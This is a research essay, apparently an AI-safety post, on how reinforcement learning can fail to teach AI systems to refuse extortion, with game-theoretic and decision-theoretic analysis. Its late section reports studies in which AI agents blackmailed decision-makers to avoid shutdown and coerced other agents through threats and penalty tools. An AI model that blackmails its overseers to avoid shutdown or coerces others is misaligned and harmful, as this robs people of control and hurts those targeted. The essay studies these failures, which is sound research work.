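| Lose 3 for sure | Lose 4 with probability 0.8 | 28% | 56% |
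| Win 32 with probability 0.1 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32 with probability 0.025 | Win 3 with probability 0.25 | 64% | 12% |

The average difference between the two halves was 36 percentage points, and in every problem it went in the direction expected if students who sampled gave rare outcomes too little weight. In the third row, the problem closest to a rare disaster, 72 per cent of the students who sampled risked losing 32, against 36 per cent of those who had read the odds.

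The students pressed a median of only 15 times per problem, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the possible loss of 32, all 12 students who saw fewer of these losses than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent presses also counted for more, as the second half of a student's sample predicted 75 per cent of final choices and the first half only 59 per cent.

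Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the students had hardly misjudged what they saw. In their own experiment with 46 students, people's probability estimates had a median correlation of 0.97 with the frequencies they had seen. The problem was that small samples usually contain too few rare events. This explanation strengthens the parallel with training, because the problem doesn't depend on human psychology and affects any learner that relies on a small sample.

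Seeing more of the rare losses does not always correct behaviour. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had people and two language models choose 100 times between a certain payoff of zero and a gamble that won 1 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. Players saw the outcomes of both options after each round, so a typical player saw about ten of the large losses. The gamble loses 0.1 per round on average, yet people took it 71 per cent of the time, and the models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, took it between 74 and 90 per cent of the time. The models avoided the gamble immediately after a loss but had mostly returned to it by the second round after the loss.

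Those were small models from 2024, and later ones do better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles, either stating the probabilities or listing 20 or 100 past outcomes. Reasoning models chose much the same way in both conditions and usually came close to maximising the expected payoff, while conversational models chose very differently in the two. Neither experiment changed any weights, because the models only read about outcomes in their prompts. Reading a record of outcomes more accurately helps only if the record includes the rare loss.

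### Results that come late

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier acts was responsible for a result. GRPO does little of this within an episode, because it gives every token, or piece of text, the same adjusted score. Later in R1-Zero's training, an episode could be up to 65,536 tokens long. If an agent gives in to a threat early in a long task and then finishes the task well, the surrender gets the same positive score as the good work that followed.

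With enough repetition, the effect of surrendering can still be detected. If surrendering lowers the chance of a passing score from 50 to 49 per cent, the difference would be twice the typical chance variation after about 20,000 attempts with a surrender and 20,000 without one. Training can easily provide that many examples of a common coding habit, but it can hardly provide that many of a response to rare threats.

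Algorithms that follow a task step by step often discount later rewards. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a standard method in which the credit for an act is the sum of the rewards that follow it, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward that comes 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.00004 of its full value. The sum stops at the end of the episode, so rewards that come afterwards don't count.

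Delayed feedback can push training in the wrong direction. If paying a blackmailer saves $100 today but attracts $1,000 of new demands next month, an episode that ends today counts only the $100 saved, so the update favors paying. More training of the same kind strengthens the mistake. Developers can correct it only by collecting the later results, tracing them back to the earlier choice and training again.

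### Traps and low-stakes alignment

Retraining cannot help once everything it was meant to protect is lost. In learning theory, an outcome from which no later action can recover is called a trap. Suppose a learner faces two doors, one safe and one leading to a trap, and cannot tell which is which. Whichever door it tries first could lead to the trap, and the learner would then find out too late. Guarantees that a learner will eventually do nearly as well as possible therefore usually assume that there are no traps or that the learner knows something about them beforehand. Simulated traps are harmless because engineers can restart the simulation, so a system can learn about traps in training if someone has included them.

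The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses a similar distinction in *low stakes alignment*. Christiano calls stakes low when no few decisions matter much, and only average behaviour matters, over periods far longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain the system. If the world changes and the system starts behaving badly, developers can train it on the new cases before the damage adds up. Christiano calls the other part of the problem "handling catastrophes", and a later note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, calls it the high-stakes setting.

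Formally, let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to at most a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision falls over time.

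Suppose the constant is 1, a decision can cost at most $1, and retraining takes 1,000 decisions. Over 100 million decisions, the allowed loss is $10 million, an average of 10 cents per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, the average falls to 1 cent. But if a single decision can cost $1 billion, the allowed loss over the first 100 million decisions is $10 quadrillion, far more than the world's total wealth, so meeting the goal would guarantee nothing.

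Small-scale extortion can fit the low-stakes picture. A shopping agent that pays a few fraudulent demands does limited damage, and its developer can retrain it after customers complain. A threat against a system that controls a power grid or a large share of a country's wealth does not fit. Acausal dealing doesn't fit either, even if each decision is small, because developers never get any results to train on. Christiano recognises a milder version of this difficulty, in which the best decision may depend on facts that developers get no feedback about for years. He proposes judging the system by expected results instead.

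### When training cannot tell two dispositions apart

When feedback is too rare, weak or late to separate two dispositions, the outcome depends on what Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris call "implicit priors" in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to the patterns whose behaviour earns reward. The implicit priors are everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others.

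The model resembles Bayesian updating, in which the final odds between two hypotheses are the initial odds multiplied by how much better one fits the evidence. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a system is three times as likely to develop a habit of paying blackmailers as a habit of refusing them. If both habits score the same on every training task, the odds are still three to one at the end, even if training has made the system much better at programming.

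Mallen and Shlegeris think that current models already show this effect. Many models probably finish training without learning certain ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never happened to try them. The missing feedback was fortunate in that case, since it left the models' behaviour closer to what they learned from text.

The priors include the effect of pretraining on text and a tendency towards patterns that need fewer parameters or less computation. An unused disposition may also fade, because a network can be simpler without it. A system could thus begin training with a sound readiness to refuse threats and lose it without ever receiving a bad score for refusing. One limit of the model, which its authors acknowledge, is that it gives little insight into cases where each update depends heavily on earlier ones, so that early accidents shape everything that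 follows.

### The objection from generalisation

All the arithmetic so far treats each situation as if it had its own weights. The strongest objection to the argument is that real networks use the same weights in every situation. A language model can learn addition without seeing every sum, and a system might similarly learn how to treat blackmailers from the millions of other things it does.

The update formula needs an extra term to allow for this. Let *s* be a rare situation and *s′* any other situation in training. The expected change in the probability of the better act in *s* is roughly proportional to the sum, over every *s′*, of

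*f*(*s′*) × *A*(*s′*) × overlap(*s*, *s′*).

The overlap measures how far a change in the weights that favours the better act in *s′* also favours the better act in *s*. It is positive if the change helps in *s* and negative if it hurts. Even a slight overlap with a common task can have more effect than rare direct feedback. Suppose a common task makes up a tenth of training and its overlap with threats is a thousandth as strong as the overlap of threats with themselves. With equal advantages, training on that task would affect the response to threats a thousand times as much as direct feedback from one threat in ten million episodes.

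Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect large effects of this kind. Training strengthens general rules more than narrow ones, because general rules are useful in more cases. Latif and colleagues show that even a small amount of direct feedback can work if it is well chosen. Their method, which does not use GRPO, reduced the measured rate of unsafe answers from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with only 30 distinct training prompts. They leave open how broadly the improvement generalises.

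The objection is right that training can change a disposition even if the situation it applies to never comes up. But training will correct a bad disposition only if what the agent learns in other situations pushes it in the right direction. An agent that learns to finish its task with the least immediate loss may generalise to giving in to extortion, while one that learns to ignore outsiders who try to steer it may generalise to refusing. Both may score equally well on ordinary work. The agent must also learn to refuse reliably enough that it still does so in the first high-stakes case, when the demand may be far larger and more persuasive than any in training.

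## Why can training fail to teach a system to resist threats?

Refusing extortion is valuable mostly because it deters threats. A deterred threat leaves no episode to score, whereas every refusal of an actual threat produces a visible loss. A small game shows how this feedback can make a system less willing to refuse, even when refusing is by far the better policy.

### The extortion game

A threatener can demand something worth 3 from an AI system, the target. If the target concedes, it loses 3 and the threatener gains 3. If it refuses, she carries out her threat, and the target loses 10 while she loses 1. If she makes no threat, neither gains or loses anything.

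The threatener knows *r*, the probability that the target will refuse. She has also bound herself to carry out the threat if it does, like the blackmailer who cannot stop her own program. Her expected gain from threatening is

3(1 − *r*) − *r* = 3 − 4*r*,

which is positive only if *r* is below 3/4. A target that refuses more often than that receives no threats. But once a threat has arrived, conceding costs 3 and refusing costs 10.

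The threshold depends on what the threatener stands to gain and lose, not on the harm to the target. If she gains *g* from a concession and loses *c* by carrying out the threat, threatening benefits her on average only if the target's refusal rate *r* is below *g*/(*g* + *c*). In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She demands $1,000. By the formula, threatening Bob is profitable only if he refuses less than two-thirds of the time.

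A target must refuse large demands more reliably than small ones to deter them. If the threatener in the first game asks for 9 instead of 3, it gains on average from threatening as long as the target refuses less than 90 per cent of the time, and the target still loses less by conceding than by refusing. So a system that refuses 80 per cent of demands, whatever their size, is safe from small demands but not from large ones.

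### How feedback wears down refusal

Suppose a training task contains a threat and the grader scores the outcome. The system makes 16 attempts, conceding in eight, which score −3 each, and refusing in eight, which score −10 each. The average score is −6.5, so training reinforces each concession by 3.5 and discourages each refusal by the same amount. Because the threat is part of the prompt, the system receives it no matter how often it has refused before. Refusing therefore can't prevent threats, and conceding always scores higher.

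A little calculus shows what this comparison leaves out. Let *t*(*r*) be the probability that the target receives a threat, given how often it refuses. Its average loss is *t*(*r*) × (3 + 7*r*), and a small increase in *r* changes that loss at the rate

7*t*(*r*) + *t*′(*r*) × (3 + 7*r*).

The term 7*t*(*r*) is the extra loss from refusing the threats that do arrive. The other term is negative wherever refusal deters threats, and it measures the loss that deterrence prevents. An update that compares different responses to the same threat estimates only the extra loss from refusing.

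When *r* is above the threshold of 3/4, there may be no threats at all. A system that would refuse 80 per cent of threats then has the same record as one that would refuse every threat, because neither ever has to choose whether to refuse. Refusal is therefore never scored. If training on other tasks makes the system more compliant, no feedback corrects the change until *r* falls below 3/4 and threats become worth making.

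In practice, some threateners will not know or care how often the target refuses, perhaps because they are careless, misinformed or keen to do harm. Let *e* be the share of potential threateners who threaten regardless of *r*. As long as *r* is above 3/4, they are the only ones who threaten, so the target loses *e*(3 + 7*r*) on average. This loss shrinks as *r* falls towards 3/4. The table gives the target's average loss per potential threatener if *e* is 1 per cent.

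| How often the target refuses | Who threatens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only those who ignore *r* | 0.100 |
| 90% | Only those who ignore *r* | 0.093 |
| 76% | Only those who ignore *r* | 0.083 |
| 74% | Everyone | 8.18 |
| 50% | Everyone | 6.50 |
| 0% | Everyone | 3.00 |

The best policy is a refusal rate just above 75 per cent. The average loss falls steadily as the refusal rate drops to that point, then jumps about a hundredfold below it. The earlier scores give no warning of the jump, because each small reduction in refusal had lowered the loss. Below the threshold, conceding to each threat still loses less than refusing it, so learning continues in the same direction until the target always concedes. It then loses 3 every time, 30 times as much as a target that always refuses.

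Gradual learning does not move a target away from always giving in. If it refuses one threat in ten, it loses 3.7 instead of 3, and its losses keep growing until it refuses three in four. It would discover the benefit of refusing only through a large jump in policy.

Refusal erodes much more slowly when it is nearly perfect than when it is merely frequent. If a system refuses 99 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no concession, so the algorithm has nothing to compare in those groups. Under the average update formula, with the weights represented by the log odds of refusing, a system whose refusal rate falls from 99 to 75 per cent spends 92 per cent of that time with a refusal rate above 90 per cent. If threats are very rare in training, the side effects of ordinary tasks will matter more than direct feedback, and they could strengthen or weaken refusal.

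### Drift, trembles and self-confirming equilibrium

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described this kind of instability in the chain-store paradox, in which a chain with shops in 20 towns faces one potential rival in each. Fighting a rival costs the chain more than sharing the market, but a reputation for fighting might keep later rivals away. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain shares. The last rival can foresee this, so fighting in the town before would not deter it, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first. Selten accepted this logic but still thought deterrence was the more sensible plan in practice.

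Three years earlier, Selten had proposed a test for such cases. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the extortion game, "never threaten" and "always refuse" form a Nash equilibrium, since a target that receives no threats loses nothing by being ready to refuse them. Selten's test assumes that each player's hand sometimes trembles, so that every possible move occasionally happens by mistake. A strategy passes if it remains a best reply when such mistakes are very rare. "Always refuse" fails because, if threats arrive by mistake with any probability *e* above zero, the target's expected payoff is 7*e* lower than if it always conceded.

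The ultimatum game has the same weakness. One player offers the other a share of a prize, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, analyse a version with only two possible offers, half the prize or a very small part of it. When players meet only once, the unfair outcome is evolutionarily stable, meaning that selection removes small departures from it, but the fair outcome is not. As long as every offer is fair, people who would accept a low offer earn as much as people who would reject one. Their numbers can therefore grow by chance, and once they make up somewhat more than half of the population, proposers earn more by making low offers.

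In 1995 John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied how such chance changes, known as drift, affect learning in the ultimatum game. They found that a readiness to reject low offers could survive if drift was stronger among the people receiving offers than among those making them. This is because drift among receivers keeps bringing back people who reject low offers, while drift among proposers keeps producing low offers, which receivers lose money by rejecting.

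A similar contest takes place in the extortion game if threateners learn too. A threatener loses 1 by threatening a target that always refuses, so threateners who ignore *r* should gradually become rarer. The target loses 7 more by refusing them than by conceding, so refusal should become rarer as well. If both sides change at a rate proportional to these differences in payoff, starting with a refusal rate of 99 per cent and careless threats from 1 per cent of potential threateners, the careless threats die out first and refusal settles at about 98.9 per cent. But if newcomers keep the share of careless threats at 1 per cent, refusal eventually falls below the threshold. The outcome therefore depends on whether something keeps supplying threats that refusal does not deter.

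In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) simulated how behaviour that nobody tests can upset an equilibrium. Their players meet for a known number of rounds. In each round, both players score 1 if they cooperate and *P* (between 0 and 1) if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores *T* (between 1 and 2) and the cooperator scores 0. By backward induction, the reasoning behind the chain-store paradox, players should defect from the start. Strategies that score above average spread through a large population, and mutation keeps reintroducing all the others at a low rate.

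When the only strategies were to cooperate up to some round and then defect, the population had a stable state near universal defection if mutation was rare enough. Lindgren and Verendel then added "Followers", who defect in the first round but switch to cooperation if the other player opens with it, and "Convincers", who cooperate in the first two rounds to get Followers to switch. Among players who always defect, a Follower does exactly as well as the rest, because nobody opens with cooperation. So Followers can become common by chance, and Convincers can then profit from them.

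In a ten-round game where *T* is 1.5, suppose a Convincer faces a Follower prepared to cooperate until the end. If the Convincer defects only in the tenth round, it earns 0 in the first, 1 in each of the next eight and 1.5 in the last, a total of 9.5. Defecting in every round would have earned 10*P*, so the Convincer does better whenever *P* is below 0.95. Across much of the payoff range, the population cycled instead of settling on defection, and it sometimes did so even when mutation was extremely rare.

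Drift helped the players in that simulation because it allowed cooperation to return. But in the extortion game, the untested response that spreads is conceding, which benefits threateners. The simulation's results also depend heavily on which strategies the modeller includes, since the same game was stable without Followers and Convincers.

Threateners might not notice at once that a system has become less ready to refuse. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which each player does what is best given her beliefs, which agree with everything she observes but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. A threatener who believes that a system always refuses will never threaten it, so she never finds out whether she is right. The system could have lost its readiness to refuse several updates ago, and it would still receive no threats until someone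 tried one and discovered that it worked. Others could then copy her.

### When the threatener is bluffing, misinformed or sincere

In the game, the threatener has committed to carrying out her threat if the target refuses. Without that commitment, she would rather drop the threat after a refusal, because she loses 1 by carrying it out and gains nothing. Let *h* be the chance that she carries it out anyway. The target then loses 10*h* on average by refusing and 3 by conceding, so conceding is better only if *h* is above 30 per cent. If she carries out one refused threat in five, the target loses an average of 2 by refusing, and the system learns to refuse from ordinary feedback.

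However, a system trained in this way may have learned only that threats are usually empty. It could still give in to a threatener who proves that she cannot back down. Software makes this easier to prove, because she can show the target the program that will carry out the threat. Bluffs are also easy to make. With *h* at one in five, threatening is worthwhile unless the target refuses about 94 per cent of the time.

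Researchers can measure whether AI agents do what they announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had language-model agents play six games over ten rounds and separately recorded what each agent privately intended, what it announced and what it finally did. This let them tell whether an agent that broke its word had planned to do so before giving it.

The threatener must also be able to tell which targets will concede. Suppose each target either always refuses or always concedes, and the threatener predicts which with accuracy *a*, threatening only those she expects to concede. On average, a target that always refuses then loses 10(1 − *a*), and one that always concedes loses 3*a*. Refusing is the better policy only if *a* is more than 10/13, or about 77 per cent. People can rarely predict a stranger's response that accurately, but someone with a copy of a system's weights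 could send the system hundreds of trial threats and count the refusals.

If the threatener cannot judge individual targets, she may decide whether to threaten based on how often targets refuse on average. A target then loses 7 by refusing and helps to protect all the others, so each target has a reason to leave the refusing to someone else. Copies of one AI system are better placed than strangers to avoid this problem, because their shared weights set the refusal rate for all of them at once. But training that scores each copy only by its own losses leaves out the protection that its refusals give the others.

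Finally, the target may not know whether it faces a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the advertisements would not be worth $100 to her apart from their effect on Bob's decision, this is extortion, and she has no reason to make the threat if she is sure Bob will refuse. If the advertisements would bring in enough customers to pay for themselves, her announcement is a warning. She would run them even if she were sure Bob would stay, so a policy of refusing to leave would not deter her.

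If a target cannot tell warnings from threats, warnings add to *e*, the demands that arrive regardless of *r*. Always refusing loses 10*e* and always conceding loses 3, so refusing is better only if such demands come from less than 30 per cent of potential threateners. Learning to recognise warnings would help, but it would also give extortionists a reason to disguise their threats as warnings, as Alice could by claiming that she had always planned to run the advertisements.

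The other person's incentives are Bob's best clue to whether she is making a real threat or giving a sincere warning. He has to ask whether she would still go ahead if she knew for certain that he would refuse. A grader who sees only the final loss cannot reward an agent for asking this question, because refusing a sincere warning and refusing a real threat can lead to exactly the same loss.

### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

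Schwarz objects that the threats a policy prevents are irrelevant to a person who has already received one, because she can no longer choose to be left alone. In the extortion game, she can lose 3 or lose 10, and FDT recommends losing 10. Even a committed follower of FDT may end up in this position, because Schwarz's blackmailer predicts very well but not perfectly.

Artifax, a commenter on Schwarz's blog, replied that with a perfect predictor, the case in which a follower of FDT does worse is impossible, because the blackmailer would never have approached her. With an imperfect predictor, such cases can occur, but less often than cases in which her reputation deters the blackmailer. Schwarz answered that the examples never assumed perfect prediction, and granted that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But Schwarz does not accept this average as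 the right test, and thinks it somewhat better to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

In the game, if 1 per cent of potential threateners ignore *r*, a target that always refuses loses 0.1 on average and a target that always concedes loses 3. Among targets that have received a threat, refusing loses 10 and conceding loses 3. Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of threats uses only the second comparison. A developer could therefore agree with FDT's defenders that always refusing is the best policy and still train the system towards conceding, as Schwarz recommends.

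LessWrong forum user dxu also replied to Schwarz, pointing out that the story does not say why you are being blackmailed. You might be the real victim, or only the version of you that the blackmailer imagined when she predicted your response. If you would refuse, dxu argued, you are probably the imagined one. This did not persuade Schwarz, who was sure of being real and saw no argument that the point bears on rational choice.

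A threatener who holds an AI system's weights can predict its answer by running a copy and showing it the threat, so the system reading the threat may be that copy. If it is, refusing would cause the threatener to leave the real system alone. Suppose the system follows causal decision theory, cares about the real system's losses, and expects the real system to concede. If it is the copy, refusing saves the real system 3. If it is the real system, it loses 7 more by refusing than by conceding. It should therefore refuse if it thinks it is more than 70 per cent likely to be the copy.

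Schwarz also doubts that an engineer who wants the highest lifetime payoff would always choose FDT, because someone might set out to punish FDT agents and offer good options to everyone else. The extortion game has a milder version of this problem when many threateners ignore *r*, because refusing them brings losses without deterring them.

Schwarz's proud follower of CDT would refuse in this game if the humiliation of submitting felt as bad as losing more than 7, because its total loss from conceding would then exceed 10. Such an agent deters threats as well as a follower of FDT does, but its pride is just as vulnerable to training. If the grader counts only the material loss, each refusal still scores −10 and each concession −3, so the updates gradually weaken whatever made the agent refuse.

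### How language models make and answer threats

Lynch and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models, acting as agents inside a simulated organisation, blackmailed decision-makers who were about to shut them down. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested whether such models behave better if their instructions state a probability, from 0 to 95 per cent, that someone will audit them. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by between 18 and 49 percentage points across three models, and the models' written reasoning increasingly took the probability into account.

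This gives some support to the assumption that threateners weigh their chances, although an audit differs from a refusal and the models were told the odds. A threatener facing a real target would have to estimate *r*. The fall also varied widely between models, which suggests that they would stop threatening at different points. Some might go on threatening targets that nearly always refuse, and those models would make up part of *e*.

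*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) examined threats between agents in an experiment where one agent tried to win another's approval. In the coercion part, 65 per cent of transcripts contained demonstrative punishment, meaning harm that the agent inflicted to make a point, and 54 per cent contained a conditional threat. The rates varied widely between models. Some never made conditional threats, while others made them in nearly every transcript.

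Two Claude models made threats in their messages in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts, but each used a tool that penalised the other agent in about a quarter of transcripts, almost always by recording its review as an obstacle to a release. Counting threatening sentences would therefore miss much of the pressure. A target that has learned to refuse explicit demands might not connect such a penalty with a demand.

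*Inter-Agent Influence* found 71 sentences in threatened agents' approval messages that mentioned the threats or their consequences, and none gave them as a reason to approve. The threats may have had no influence on those approvals, or the agents may have given in and justified the decision on other grounds, as people often do. In either case, a grader who checks an agent's stated reasons would find no sign that it gave in. To tell the two apart, developers would have to compare how often the same agent approves the same request with and without a threat.

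Models also do not always concede to threats. King's College London describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which language models played rival leaders. The models used battlefield nuclear weapons in nearly all the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in three quarters of them, with little sign of horror at the prospect. Threats often led the other side to escalate. Retaliating is different from refusing, although it might look like resistance to extortion. Refusal limits the target's loss to 10 in the extortion game, whereas each hostile reply in a nuclear crisis can bring on a larger threat.

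## What does feedback teach when a system meets predictors or copies of itself?

Scoring a system's responses to actual threats leaves out the threats that a readiness to refuse would have prevented. Feedback has a similar gap when a system meets predictors or copies of itself. Changing the system's weights changes its own behaviour, what a predictor expects of it, and what its copies do, but the usual training methods count only the change in its own behaviour. As a result, training on frequent, immediate feedback can lower the system's reward.

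### Newcomb's problem as a training task

Suppose that a system faces Newcomb's problem many times in training, and let *p* be the probability that its policy one-boxes. The predictor can read the weights, so it knows *p*, but it cannot foresee the random numbers that the system will use to pick its words. It therefore puts a prize of 10 in the opaque box with probability *p*. The visible box holds 1. Let *x* be 1 if the system one-boxes and 0 if it takes both boxes. If we subtract 1 from every payoff to keep the formula short, the expected reward is

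10*p* − *x*.

A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* applies this formula to standard training. Since *x* equals *p* on average, the average reward is 9*p*. It rises with *p*, from 0 for a system that always two-boxes to 9 for one that always one-boxes.

Now let *p* be 0.5, and suppose that eight of a group's sixteen attempts one-box and eight two-box. The opaque box is worth 5 on average to every attempt, so the one-boxers score 4 and the two-boxers score 5. The group average is 4.5, so training pushes one-boxing down by 0.5 and two-boxing up by 0.5. If *p* falls to 0.49 as a result, the average reward drops to 4.41. Two-boxers score 1 more than one-boxers at every value of *p*, so *p* keeps falling.

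The missing part shows up in the calculus. If θ is the log odds of one-boxing, *p* changes with θ at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), and the average reward changes at the rate

10*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) = 9*p*(1 − *p*).

The term with the 10 is the weights' effect on the prediction, and the other term is their effect on the act. The standard policy-gradient estimate contains only the effect on the act, −*p*(1 − *p*), so it has the wrong sign for every *p* between 0 and 1.

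This follows from an assumption in the algorithm's derivation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment's response to an act influences which episodes occur but does not depend on the weights, so the terms describing it drop out of the derivation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* states explicitly that only the policy depends on the weights and everything else counts as constant. This assumption holds for a mathematics exercise but not for Newcomb's problem, where the prediction is part of the environment and depends on the weights.

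*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives a more general reason why such learning resembles CDT. When an agent learns from its own exploration, no hidden factor influences both its exploratory acts and its rewards, so the difference in reward between two acts measures what the acts cause. In Newcomb's problem, the weights do influence both the act and the prediction. But all sixteen attempts in a group share the same weights, and so the same prediction, and differ only in their random numbers. Comparing them shows only the extra 1 from the visible box.

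A follower of EDT who knew her own *p* exactly would take both boxes too, because she would learn nothing more about the prediction from her act. Philosophers call this reasoning the tickle defence. Commenters on the Kimi experiment disagreed about whether to describe the usual algorithms as CDT or as EDT with a tickle defence, but both descriptions imply two-boxing here.

Subtracting the group's average doesn't cause the problem either. Without the subtraction, one-boxing would get an upward push of 4 and two-boxing a push of 5. The two probabilities must add up to one, so they can't both rise, and on average two-boxing would still become more likely because its push is stronger. The researchers who trained Kimi point out that leaving out the subtraction mostly adds noise.

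### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The Kimi experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs the player 1 and gives the other player 2.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| System cooperates | 1 each | System −1, copy 2 |
| System defects | System 2, copy −1 | 0 each |

Let *p* now be the probability that the policy cooperates. The copy has the same weights, so it also cooperates with probability *p*. Cooperating earns 2*p* − 1 on average and defecting earns 2*p*. The system's average reward is therefore 2*p* − *p* = *p*, the cooperation rate. Yet defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so training reinforces defection until the average reward is close to zero.

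Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts cooperate, and a grader scores each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15. The cooperators score 0.47 and the defectors 1.6, and the group average is 0.75. Each cooperating attempt gets a downward push of 0.28, and each defecting attempt an upward push of 0.85.

This is Newcomb's problem with a smaller prize, since the reward is 2*p* − *x* instead of 10*p* − *x*. For any prize *b* greater than 1, the average reward (*b* − 1)*p* rises with *p*, but the expected update is always −*p*(1 − *p*), which does not depend on *b*. A system therefore learns to two-box at the same rate whether it stands to lose 2 or a million by becoming predictable as a two-boxer.

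An ordinary road test can mislead in the same way. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful days come out better because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But the test measures only the effect of driving carefully for a day among people who do not expect it. Once other drivers know that a whole fleet is timid, they cut in, journeys take much longer than the test suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

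### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues proved a general result about value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each act will bring in each state, revise the estimates as rewards come in, and mostly pick acts with high estimates. In their setting, the rewards and the next state may depend directly on the learner's policy as well as on the act.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it takes has the highest expected value, given that the environment has already responded to that policy. Always one-boxing fails this test because, once the predictor has filled the box for a reliable one-boxer, taking both boxes would earn 1 more. Always two-boxing passes because one-boxing would only give up the visible prize.

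The theorem has two main conditions:

- In the long run, the learner almost never picks an act whose estimated value is noticeably below the best.
- If the policy settles down, the learner's estimates approach the true values of the acts under that policy.

If both conditions hold and the policy converges, it converges to a policy that is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Three standard methods, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, meet the accuracy condition if they store a separate estimate for every act in every state, never stop trying all the acts, and use suitable learning rates. The environment's response must also vary continuously with the policy, so that a small change in the policy never causes a sudden jump.

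In this version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner can converge only to two-boxing. In a symmetric game against a copy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players following it are in a Nash equilibrium, so only defection is ratifiable in the prisoner's dilemma. Consider a coordination game in which each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. It has three ratifiable policies: always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 and *b* otherwise. A learner may therefore settle on *b* and get half the reward it could.

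A learner's policy may never converge. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. One common kind of learner takes the act that looks best, apart from a shrinking share of random trials, so it never mixes evenly and its policy never settles. Other learners can mix, but Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem in which one of these also almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy there is an even mixture, and the learner moves away from it whenever it comes close. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, simulations suggest that even the long-run share of each move keeps oscillating, though the researchers could not prove it.

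A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. For example, choosing each city half the time gives the highest chance of escaping Death. When the rewards for the two cities differ, some learners find the best mixture if they reduce their experimenting slowly enough. Learners can therefore reach the best policy in some Newcomb-like situations, but the theorem rules this out wherever that policy requires passing up an available gain, as one-boxing does.

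A learner that stops experimenting faces a weaker restriction, namely that the acts it still takes must be equally good. Any policy that always does the same thing satisfies this, including always one-boxing. A system that starts training as a one-boxer and never tries two-boxing will keep one-boxing, for the same reason that groups of identical attempts produce no update. Sparse feedback therefore preserves the better policy in this case, while more exploration would cause the system to lose it.

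The theorem does not cover the policy-gradient methods used to train language models, which Bell and colleagues left to later work. The derivations above give the same result for those methods in two simple cases.

Retraining on fresh data may not help either. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study systems whose release changes the environment they work in. The usual approach is to release a policy, find the best policy for the resulting environment, release that, and repeat. This can end in a policy that is the best response to the environment it creates but worse than another policy would have been. Suppose a company releases a system that one-boxes 90 per cent of the time. In its records, two-boxing earned 1 more, whether the opaque box was full or empty. The company retrains the system to two-box, and the predictor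 stops filling the box. Two-boxing still has an advantage of 1 in the new records, but average reward has fallen from 8.1 to 0.

### When the prediction follows the act

All of this assumes that the predictor knows the system's probabilities but not its random draws. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the player cannot defeat it by randomising. An ordinary learner does well in these versions. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing scores 8.9 on average (0.99 × 10 − 1) and two-boxing scores 0.1, so standard training teaches one-boxing.

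The same goes for copies. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines two copies that share their random numbers as well as their weights, so they always act alike. Cooperating then earns 1 and defecting earns 0, so training rewards cooperation. The commenter concludes that standard training is not very deeply connected to causal decision theory (CDT). It resembles CDT because the random draws that decide an act are normally independent of everything else in the environment.

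Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI because a system can at least act pseudo-randomly, and anyone with its code can estimate the probability of each action by running it repeatedly. Developers could give copies the same random numbers in training but rarely do.
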